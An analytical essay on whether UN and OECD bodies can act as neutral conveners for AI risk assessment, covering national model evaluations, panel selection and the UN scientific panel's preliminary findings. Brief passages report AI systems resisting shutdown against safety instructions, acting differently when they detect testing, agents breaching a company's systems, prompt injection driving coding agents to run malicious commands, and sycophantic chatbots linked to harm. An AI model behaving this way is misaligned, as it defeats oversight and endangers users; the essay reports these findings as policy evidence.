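# Can an Intergovernmental Body Be a Neutral Convener for AI Risk Assessment and Good Practice?

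## The question and the organisations involved

Most governments must decide whether their ministries and hospitals may use artificial intelligence (AI) systems built by foreign companies, what to require of the sellers and what harm to prepare for. These decisions need a risk assessment, a judgement of what harm AI could cause, how likely and severe it is, and how sure the assessors are. Few governments can make that judgement alone, so since 2019 states have given part of the work to intergovernmental bodies, which are organisations whose member states set their mandate. The main ones are the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It is an open question whether such a body can gather evidence and spread good practice in a way that rival governments and companies trust.

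### Evidence from the seller or from a rival

In May 2026, a government assessing DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone may download and run, had two different accounts of how capable it was. The developer reported results level with those of American models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran separate tests and judged it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

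Both sets of numbers can be accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, a collection of hard science questions, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own figure of 90% correct answers, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, requires a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The disagreement is mostly about which tests should count. CAISI's selection is arguably better, because it fixed its list before it saw any results and a private test is harder to train for. But outsiders cannot rerun a private test, so they have to trust CAISI on the most important part of the evidence.

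CAISI also has a stake. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and promised "continued U.S. leadership in AI". This does not make the measurements wrong, but it leaves a government in Jakarta or Lima choosing between the claims of a seller and those of the seller's geopolitical rival.

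That position is common. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The UN Panel (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods. The Panel also reported that few countries build such models. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

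Even a foreign agency with expertise can lose access to an AI model. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version. Two weeks later the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Anyone outside the United States who wants to examine such a model needs the developer's consent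 and may also need the US government's.

### What a convener can do

States have mostly answered this problem with conveners, which bring parties together and run a shared process but have no power to bind them. A regulator writes rules that companies must follow. An inspector can examine a site or a system without its owner's consent, and an enforcer can fine a company or take its product off the market. The American order to Anthropic used enforcement power, and neither the UN nor the OECD has any comparable power over AI companies.

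RTR, the Austrian telecommunications and media regulator, says in its guide to international organisations working on AI that the UN Panel is neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. The Panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), tasks it with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and excludes military AI. The resolution gives the Panel no right to demand models, log files or safety tests, so it relies on published research and on what companies and governments agree to share.

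The UN's own staff have an even smaller role, at least on paper. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted the UN to give the Panel administrative and logistical support but stay out of its working procedures and the content of its reports. On that view, the UN convenes the experts who do the assessment.

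Intergovernmental work can produce binding law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI in May 2024, and the European Union ratified it two years later. Such a treaty sets out what the states that join it owe each other and their citizens, but a health ministry can't use it to find out how dangerous a particular model is.

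A body that cannot bind anyone still seems to need neutrality, because those who dislike its findings can ignore them. Whoever runs the process helps decide who takes part and which evidence the group considers, and a government that distrusts those choices has no legal reason to heed the result. A convener that loses a government's trust has very little influence left, whereas a regulator can still fine a company that no longer trusts it.

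Monitoring is the continuous collection and analysis of evidence on AI capabilities, incidents and safeguards. A risk assessment is a judgement made at a particular date, and monitoring supplies the evidence for the next one. Good practice means ways of managing AI risk that practitioners share and recommend but the law does not require. For example, a developer follows good practice when it invites outside specialists to attack its model before release because its peers have found this useful. If a statute requires the developer to do this, it is complying with regulation.

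### Who belongs and what they produce

The UN has the widest membership, and two of its AI bodies are new. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity for three years. It produces one report a year, with shorter thematic briefs in between. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. It announced its first brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel's political counterpart is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI and exchange good practice. Each meeting ends with a summary by its two co-chairs.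 The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report is due in time for it, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*.

Two older UN agencies also work on AI. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, produced a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and a questionnaire that governments can use to check how ready their laws and institutions are for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the agency for telecommunications, runs the annual AI for Good summit. It also leads, with UNESCO, the working group that coordinates AI work across the UN system.

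The OECD is a smaller organisation of mostly high-income countries, and its strengths are data and policy analysis. It keeps a database of national AI policies and a monitor that tracks AI incidents reported in the world's news. In July 2024 the OECD joined forces with the Global Partnership on AI (OECD, 2024), a separate initiative that fifteen founding members had launched in 2020. The partnership now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Its members include the United States, India and Brazil, but not China or Russia. A new member must adhere to the OECD's AI principles, pay 20,000 euros a year and get the consent of every existing member.

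The G7 is a group of seven large, rich democracies with no permanent staff of its own. In May 2023 it launched the Hiroshima process, which led to a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which organisations voluntarily publish reports on how they manage AI risk. By RTR's count, 56 companies and other organisations take part.

National AI safety institutes run tests, whereas the organisations described so far discuss, collect and publish. Ten members founded a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described them as technical organisations. In December 2025 the group was renamed the International Network for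 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network exchanges methods and has no authority over its members.

The UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what such institutes can do. The British and American institutes published it a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and before the planned date for making the model downloadable. They tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. No UN body has produced anything comparable in speed or detail, but this is again an assessment of a Chinese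 product by two governments with a stake in the matter.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do not qualify for this list because their members are not governments, although they write many of the technical standards that AI companies use and have members in most countries. ISO has 173 members, each the national standards body of a different country. Some of these bodies are part of the state and others are wholly private in origin. ISO itself says that, unlike the UN's members, its members are not government delegations. The IEC works in the same way through national committees. Government experts often help to write the standards, but governments do not set either organisation's mandate.

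### From the OECD principles to the UN Panel

On 22 May 2019 the OECD's council adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, with five principles for AI systems and five recommendations to governments. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, adopted principles based largely on the OECD's. So principles written by a fairly narrow group of countries could win acceptance well beyond that group, at least while they were general and did not require anyone to hand over evidence.

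The UN moved later, in 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and the advisory body finished its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that September. The body was temporary and answered to the Secretary-General, and governments wanted something longer-lasting that would answer to all of them. At the Summit of the Future, also in September 2024, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology in which they agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traces its origin to that agreement.

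Agreeing on the details took most of another year, with Costa Rica and Spain leading the talks. The main disagreement, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), was over how much the Dialogue should be able to decide. Each version of the text committed governments to less than the one before. The draft of June 2025 pointed towards a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which the July draft replaced with a negotiated declaration. In the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue only consult governments on "common understandings", which feed into a later review of the Compact.

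The UN General Assembly adopted that text without a vote on 26 August 2025. No state objected strongly enough to force a vote, but that does not mean every state supported the text. RTR calls the Panel a permanent mechanism, but the Assembly kept the option of deciding whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue, at a review during the session that opens in September 2027. By then the Panel will have published one comprehensive report.

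The UN's and OECD's work has since become linked. The OECD commented on the advisory body's interim report in 2024 and sent proposals for the Global Dialogue in April 2026, and the UN Panel's preliminary report draws on OECD resources, including the incident monitor. Sharing these resources is sensible because a second news-scraping database would add little. But any slant in what the OECD collects can pass into the work of a UN body with a far wider membership.

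### Three jobs and two conditions

A body that can neither regulate nor inspect may still do three jobs for governments: assess risk, monitor AI over time, and help practitioners share good practice. Success at one job is little evidence that the body can do the others. Forty scientists can write a risk assessment largely from published work. Monitoring has no end date, and companies hold much of the information it needs, with no duty to give it to the UN or the OECD. Good practice has to come from the people who build and deploy the systems, many of whom work for firms with commercial interests.

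All three jobs require money and neutrality, meaning not siding with any party that has a stake in the answer. The two are hard to separate. The General Assembly's August 2025 resolution asked for staff support "within existing resources" and encouraged states, foundations and the private sector to make voluntary contributions, provided these are public. A company whose models the Panel assesses may therefore also help fund the Panel.

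## What neutrality means for an international organisation

People often use "neutrality" loosely to mean one of three other qualities. Independence is freedom from instruction or pressure by governments, companies, donors or the host organisation. Credibility means that users have reason to believe the findings are technically sound. Legitimacy means that those affected accept that the process was fair and represented them. A body can have one of these and lack the others, and the remedy depends on which is missing. For example, more peer review won't satisfy critics who object that a panel has no African members.

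### Having one quality and lacking another

A campaign group that wants to ban facial recognition and lives on small donations may be fully independent, since no government or company can tell it what to write, but it isn't neutral. An interpreter whom one government employs at a trade negotiation may be neutral, translating both sides faithfully, but her employer could dismiss her for it, and the other delegation can't tell whether that threat has influenced a particular sentence. Independence matters to a convener largely because outsiders can check it. They can find out who pays the staff, who can dismiss them and which conflict-of-interest rules apply, but they can rarely observe neutrality directly, because it depends on why people wrote what they wrote.

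CAISI, the American testing centre, is credible but not independent. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores exactly, but it works for a government that competes with China. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, had a different problem in its early years. According to *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), its founders prioritised peer review and careful vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries then began to question how few scientists and perspectives from their countries the process included, which they could do while accepting all of the physics.

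Cash and colleagues studied how scientific information reaches decision makers in American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information has to be credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to a choice that somebody faces). Each quality has a threshold, and strength in two doesn't make up for falling short on the third. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment as an example of missing salience. The governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions its scientists asked, and largely ignored it. In their journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they likewise argued that efforts to put science to use work better when they raise these qualities together.

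Raising them together is hard, because a measure that helps one often hurts another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but readers may suspect that politics shaped the science. The negotiators of the UN Panel faced this problem. Oweke, the former negotiator, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc of developing countries wanted a light channel through which governments could guide the Panel, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fervently opposed any such channel. In the terms used here, the developing countries were mostly asking for legitimacy and the richer countries for independence, and both could honestly say they wanted a panel people would trust.

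Cash's team counted lack of bias as part of legitimacy. The two are worth separating because legitimacy depends on what people perceive. Everyone can be satisfied with a biased process for years if nobody notices the bias, and people may not accept a process even when it is neutral.

### Neutral between whom?

A convener on AI has to be neutral between states, companies, scientific views and policies. Neutrality between states means treating a weakness in a Chinese model the same way as that weakness in an American one. Neutrality between companies is a separate requirement, even within one country. A panel could treat the United States and China fairly but still rely on test data from the two firms that chose to cooperate. Its report would then describe those firms' safeguards in detail and make a smaller competitor look careless.

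A neutral international organisation holds every scientific claim to the same standard of evidence, whoever makes it, and leaves the choice of policy to governments. For example, a panel can report that a model helps attackers break into networks without recommending that governments license such models. The UN Panel must show this kind of restraint because its reports are required to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

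Achieving one of these kinds of neutrality can undermine another. Reserving seats for each region helps reassure states, but it may fill a panel with people who trained in the same few departments and share their assumptions. Policy neutrality is probably the hardest to achieve, because the choice of question already influences policy. A report on AI agents that escape human control and a report on AI and unemployment will push legislators towards different laws, even if neither makes any recommendations.

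Neutral procedure is also different from neutral effect. A procedure is neutral if it applies the same rules regardless of who gains, while an effect is neutral if it leaves the parties' relative positions unchanged. Hardly any useful finding has a neutral effect. A drought forecast, for example, raises the price of grain, which helps traders who hold stocks and hurts buyers, even though the forecaster has taken no side. It therefore makes sense to demand neutral procedure from a convener, but not neutral effect. Effects can still be a warning sign. If ten findings in a row damage the same country, its government has good reason to examine how the panel chose its topics.

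### Why states create bodies they do not fully control

A government that helps to set up an international organisation gives up some control over what that organisation does. *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) treats this as part of the attraction. It assumes that states use organisations to achieve their own ends, and identifies centralisation and independence as the two properties that make formal organisations useful. Centralisation reduces the number of arrangements that governments need. Ten governments would need 45 arrangements to exchange incident reports in pairs, but only ten if they all reported to one office. Independence is useful because an office that no single member controls can do things that would look suspicious if a member did them, such as comparing the members' AI models.

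This kind of theory treats the organisation as a tool. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), argued that international organisations have ends of their own. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, they argued that these organisations have power because people defer to bodies that follow impersonal rules, and because the staff of such bodies know things that others don't. Abbott and Snidal's kind of theory expects an organisation to reduce the gaps in what states know about each other. Barnett and Finnemore pointed out that doing so opens a new gap, between what the organisation knows and what all of the states know. This gap matters if the staff have their own aims, and every detailed study of an international organisation they had found showed an agenda distinct from its members' wishes.

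They also described how organisations can defeat their own purposes. Rules help staff handle complicated work predictably, but in time staff can put following the rules ahead of the goal. Specialists divide up the work and stop seeing past their own part of it. This suggests that a risk panel could fail without being biased, if its secretariat kept producing an annual report on schedule and in the approved format long after governments had stopped finding it useful.

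When an international body goes wrong, the cause may be the staff who run it or the states that own it. In *Making International Institutions Work*, Lall (2023) compared the two using data on 54 institutions and firmly concluded that states are the greater danger. According to Lall, the performance ratings date from 2008 to 2018 and come from five donor governments (Australian, British, Danish, Dutch and Swedish) and a network that assesses multilateral organisations. Lall used two measures of each institution's autonomy, the first based on its formal rules. The second measured autonomy in practice, using a survey of senior staff on matters such as who really sets the agenda, and financial records showing how much money came from sources other than states.

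Institutions' formal autonomy was almost unrelated to their autonomy in practice (a correlation of −0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Across the six sets of ratings, practical autonomy had an average correlation of 0.54 with good performance, compared with −0.04 for formal autonomy. With other differences between institutions held constant, a typical increase in practical autonomy (one standard deviation) was associated with a move from the middle of the performance ranking to about the 74th percentile, compared with the 52nd for the same increase in formal autonomy.

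Lall also examined where practical autonomy comes from, and the results are discouraging for a convener. Institutions had more of it if they worked closely with many partners other than states and did work that governments find hard to observe. The correlation with autonomy was 0.62 for running field operations, −0.35 for monitoring whether states comply with policies, and −0.64 for helping states reach agreements. The monitoring result weakened once Lall controlled for other factors, but the result for agreements held up. *Making International Institutions Work* compares three food agencies and finds the same pattern. The World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development have real autonomy and a reputation for effectiveness, while states dominate the Food and Agriculture Organization, which is notorious for poor performance. The agencies' formal rules do not explain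 the difference.

An AI panel doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, since it mostly reads research and writes reports. But a convener's work, such as inviting people, chairing meetings and circulating drafts, is very easy to monitor. If Lall is right, a founding resolution that declares a panel independent is very weak evidence that it will be.

Good performance and autonomy reinforce each other, and Lall acknowledges that the tests can't fully separate cause from effect. The raters are donor governments, whose idea of good performance may differ from that of the countries an agency serves. An agency could also perform well without being neutral, for example by delivering food efficiently while favouring one side in a civil war. A review published for the American Political Science Association, *Making International Institutions Work* (2024), adds that institutions with similar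 autonomy perform very differently, and that Lall's book leaves the ambitions of the staff, which are Barnett and Finnemore's concern, largely unexamined. Autonomy from states seems to help on average, but how an organisation uses it depends on its staff.

### The argument for a neutral convener, and its weak points

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, made an early case for applying this kind of thinking to AI. Their eleven-strong team included Snidal, co-author of the 1998 article, and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Among other bodies they described an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, which would build a scientific consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. They expected it to struggle with politicisation and with the small amount of research available to it. The general argument for such a body has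 four premises:

1. Rival parties need common facts about AI risk.
2. They distrust the facts that the other side supplies.
3. A body of states can be detached enough to supply facts that both sides accept.
4. Governments and companies will believe the findings and use them.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance of holding.

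Some parties benefit when there are no agreed facts, which weakens the first premise. A company facing a costly safety rule gains time while the harm is disputed. A government that has found a flaw in a rival's model may prefer to keep it secret. Cash and colleagues observed that opponents of an assessment's implications will emphasise uncertainty and disagreement to damage its credibility. Even rivals who agree on every fact may want different things, because one cares more about winning a race than about accidents along the way.

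This objection defeats the premise as a claim about all rivals, but a narrower claim still holds. Health ministries and bank supervisors in most countries use systems they cannot test, and they need evidence from someone other than the seller or the seller's competitor. That need gives a convener an audience, but it gives no reason to expect a shared report to settle the differences between the United States and China.

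One can argue against the second premise that trust is irrelevant when anyone can check a result. CAISI, for example, confirmed DeepSeek's science score without a neutral intermediary. On this view, governments should fund public tests and shared data, which would mostly remove the need to decide whom to trust.

It would go away for models that anyone can download and tests that anyone can run, but not for models that a company keeps on its own servers, private tests, or accidents that only the company's engineers saw. Replication also can't settle which tests matter, which was the main dispute over DeepSeek's model. The second premise therefore holds for only part of the evidence, but that part includes much of what a government would most like to know.

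Barnett and Finnemore raise the deepest objection to the third premise. A body of states is obviously not detached from states, but they add that an organisation gains influence by appearing "impersonal, technocratic, and neutral", so the appearance is no evidence that it is neutral. They note that UN peacekeepers draw part of their authority from claiming to be neutral, and that UN officials work hard not to look like the instrument of any great power. While appearing neutral, an organisation also sorts the world into categories, and "to classify is to engage in an act of power". The UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee affects what happens to thousands of people. According to Barnett and Finnemore, the agency's officials also came to see refugees as powerless by definition, and so saw no need to consult them about being sent home.

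The same problem arises with AI. Somebody has to decide whether a wave of layoffs counts as a harm from AI, and whether a model that deceives its testers has caused an incident or only revealed a hazard. No neutral definitions exist to settle these questions. But the objection applies to every bureaucracy, including CAISI, and the premise requires only a body that is detached enough compared with the alternatives. A body whose members have opposed interests has some protection that a national agency lacks, because a definition that favours the United States too much will displease China, and vice versa. This protection fails where members' interests coincide. Most governments, for example, would rather not have outsiders assess their military AI, and the UN Panel's mandate excludes it.

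As for the fourth premise, whether a finding is believed depends on the audience as well as on the finding. Most officials can't judge a technical claim themselves. Cash and colleagues found that people in this position look instead at who took part, how the process ran and whether the organisation has been right before. Anyone who expects to lose from a finding has a reason to find fault with the participants, the process or the track record. *Contesting and Integrating Multiple Ways of Knowing in Collaborative Natural Resource Governance* describes something similar in a local land-management group. Producers with generations of ties to the land often rejected scientific claims that conflicted with their own experience, and participants put forward whichever kind of knowledge suited their aims.

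The best reply is that scientists can build a track record as users learn whether they got it right. On AI, this may happen quickly. If a panel writes in July that a capability will probably arrive within a year, readers can check the forecast the following July, whereas a climate forecast may take decades to test. But a panel that is badly wrong in its first report will have no long record of success to offset the error. Belief also doesn't guarantee use, since people could ignore the Global Biodiversity Assessment without doubting its findings.

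### A sound finding that burdens two countries

Suppose a panel reviews the evidence and concludes that models above a certain capability level can guide an untrained person through an attack on a hospital's network. Companies in only two countries build such models. Hospitals around the world start to demand expensive safeguards, the companies lose sales, and the governments of both countries call the panel biased.

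The finding is sound, so credibility is not in question. Its effect is uneven, but that alone doesn't make the panel partial. One way to check is to ask whether the panel would have published the same words about companies from two other countries. If so, it took no side. Softening the finding to spare the two governments would fail this check, because the panel would be protecting the sellers at the expense of hospitals and their patients.

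The two governments could still have a fair complaint if cheap models from a dozen countries do more damage through fraud and the panel never examined them. They could also have one if the capability threshold sits just above the best model from a third country for no reason supported by the evidence. A panel can guard against such charges, and help its legitimacy, by publishing its reasons for choosing a topic and a threshold before it starts work, and by letting the companies correct factual errors without giving them a veto over the conclusions.

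A panel on AI cannot entirely avoid lopsided findings. American and Chinese institutions build most of the notable models, so nearly anything worth reporting about the most capable systems will mainly concern those two countries.

### Equal space for a view that almost no expert holds

Suppose that 38 of a panel's 40 members conclude from the evidence that AI agents can carry out such attacks with little human help. The other two insist that no AI system will ever be able to. The chair wants to be fair and gives each view ten pages.

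A panel that gives two scientific views equal weight when experts divide 95 to 5 is neutral between its members only superficially. It isn't neutral between the views, because it accepts weaker evidence for one of them. A minister who skims the report will reasonably infer that experts are evenly split. This gives anyone who benefits from doubt about the risk an advantage that the evidence doesn't support, so the panel has in effect taken their side.

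Dropping the two dissenters would also be risky. Cash and colleagues warn that a process can lose legitimacy if it limits sceptics' participation to protect its credibility. A better report would state the minority view accurately, say how few members hold it, set out their best evidence and explain why the other 38 were not persuaded. That might take one page or six, depending on how much evidence there is.

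A headcount of experts is only a rough guide, and on AI it may be rougher than usual. Industry funds much of the research, and Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that this skews the field towards commercial applications and away from the effects on society. A view can be rare among experts because it is wrong, or because few people have had the money to investigate it. The panel should therefore tell readers which explanation it thinks applies, and what result would change the majority's mind.

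## How expert panels assess AI risk for governments

If two of a panel's 40 members dissent, the panel needs a rule for who decides the final text. Governments have tried three rules. For climate and biodiversity assessments, governments decide the final text of the summaries. For the International AI Safety Report, they left that decision to a chair and a team of writers, and for the UN Panel, they left it to the 40 members.

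### Who decides at each stage

The IPCC began in 1988. Its counterpart for nature, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), started in 2012 and copied much of the IPCC's procedure. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired it since then.

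| Decision | IPCC and IPBES | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors? | An elected group of scientists chooses from nominees whom governments and organisations put forward | The chair recruits the writers, and governments nominate an advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who sets the questions? | Scientists draft an outline and governments approve it | The chair and writers, within the governments' commission | The members, within the General Assembly's resolution |
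| Who reviews drafts? | Outside experts, then experts and governments together | The advisory panel and outside reviewers | The members (the resolution requires no outside review) |
| Who approves the text? | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters as a whole | The chair and writers | The members, by "broad consensus" |

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where scientists draft the outline. After governments approve the outline, the IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists elected by member governments, chooses the authors. Any qualified expert can comment on the first draft. Experts and governments can both comment on the second, and the authors must answer every comment in writing. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and received 78,007 comments.

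In the last stage, government delegates and authors spend a week or more reviewing the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments must approve each sentence by consensus, and the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. IPBES works in much the same way. A standing panel of 25 scientists, five from each UN region, selects its authors, and governments and other organisations can request topics for future assessments.

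The International AI Safety Report has no approval stage. Its advisory panel, whose members were nominated by about 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN, comments on drafts but can't veto them. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, describes the 2024 interim version as the first time the international community came together to build a shared scientific understanding of advanced AI. Full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026, so this design has produced roughly one report a year. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on one person, Bengio. He often warns in public about catastrophic risks from AI, and people who find those warnings overblown may discount the report without reading it.

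States appoint the UN Panel's members, as they indirectly do at the IPCC, but have no more control over its text than over that of Bengio's report. A government that dislikes a draft can't hold it up, and the founding resolution gives it no right to see one. The main drawback of the IPCC's way of winning political acceptance is that it is slow. The UN Panel can work much faster, but no government has endorsed its findings.

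### Choosing 40 members from 2,600 applicants

The UN General Assembly set the selection rules in resolution 79/325, which founded the Panel in August 2025. It told the Secretary-General to publish criteria, hold an open call and recommend 40 people. Selection is based on expertise in AI and related fields and on interdisciplinary perspective, with a balance of regions and of men and women. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and nobody who works for the UN can serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest and, if appointed, continue to disclose them. Governments may nominate people, but the Secretary-General only has to give their nominees "due consideration".

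The call for candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had carried out an independent review of the candidates. All three also help to staff the Panel's secretariat.

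The General Assembly appointed all 40 proposed experts, though not unanimously, for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The resolution does not provide for staggered terms, so the Panel could lose all its members at once, just as it has begun to build a track record.

The Panel's 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. American and Chinese nationals hold 10% of the seats, although institutions in their countries build most of the notable AI models. That imbalance probably helps the Panel with countries that buy AI but don't build it. It also limits members' first-hand knowledge of the most advanced systems, though nationality is a poor guide to where someone trained or works.

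The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who has won the Nobel Peace Prize. The co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and "hear views". The Panel has written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments therefore have some influence over what the Panel studies, but none over its findings. Developing countries had asked for a stronger version of this channel in the negotiations.

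### What the Panel reported after three months

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Since March, the Panel had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report covers seven areas, from AI research to child safety, and has 386 references.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's main warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It cites FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning on which the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and a study which found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. Methods for controlling such agents have not improved as quickly. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are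 being tested, so a good safety result may only show how a model behaves during tests.

Some of the Panel's evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, after it began using advanced AI models to look for them, it fixed 423. Attackers with the same models could find the same bugs. They can also target AI coding agents. In one study, instructions hidden in documents and code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

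Other findings concern harm already happening to people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The Panel linked chatbots that flatter and agree with their users to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It also cited research in which further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims from models optimised for persuasion to be likely misinformation. These findings differ in strength, since the figure for abuse material is a count, while part of the case on chatbots and suicide consists of allegations in lawsuits that courts have yet to decide.

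Having members from many countries helps the Panel most with languages. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A testing institute in London or Washington has little reason to look for that error, but it matters a great deal to a health ministry in the Horn of Africa. A panel with members from Ethiopia and Uganda is more likely to report it.

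The Panel said policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They can decide now with too little scientific grounding, or wait for better evidence and find that it comes too late. The executive summary mentions only the second danger, so a minister who reads only the summary will see an argument for acting early rather than a dilemma. The Panel called the problem "serious but not insurmountable" and suggested tests in realistic working environments, methods for examining the inside of a model, and continued measurement after release.

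The Panel was frank about what it did not know. Early research on jobs is mixed. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel could not tell whether time saved on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood". It also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence on whether they work, which is a problem for any body that hopes to recommend good practice.

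### The military exclusion

Resolution 79/325 confines both the Panel and the Global Dialogue to the "non-military domain". The Panel took this to exclude autonomous weapons and the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. It can therefore assess whether a model would help a terrorist cell make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army do so, even if the model and the test are the same. The resolution does not define "military", so it is unclear whether the Panel can assess hacking by intelligence services.

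The exclusion of military AI matters little to a hospital or a school. But a government that wants to know how dangerous AI is overall gets an incomplete assessment, and nobody can tell from the Panel's work how much is missing. The exclusion was probably still worth accepting, because it is hard to imagine the main military powers letting the resolution pass without a vote if 40 scientists had been free to assess their weapons.

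### Does "broad consensus" hide disagreement?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that its report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. The report includes no dissenting notes or count of members for or against any finding, so readers can't tell how many members support its statement that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

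The word "may" is also vague. IPCC authors grade their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. They also use fixed terms for probability, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. The UN Panel used no such scale, so its "may" could mean a 1% or a 60% chance, and members who disagree about the probability could all sign the same sentence.

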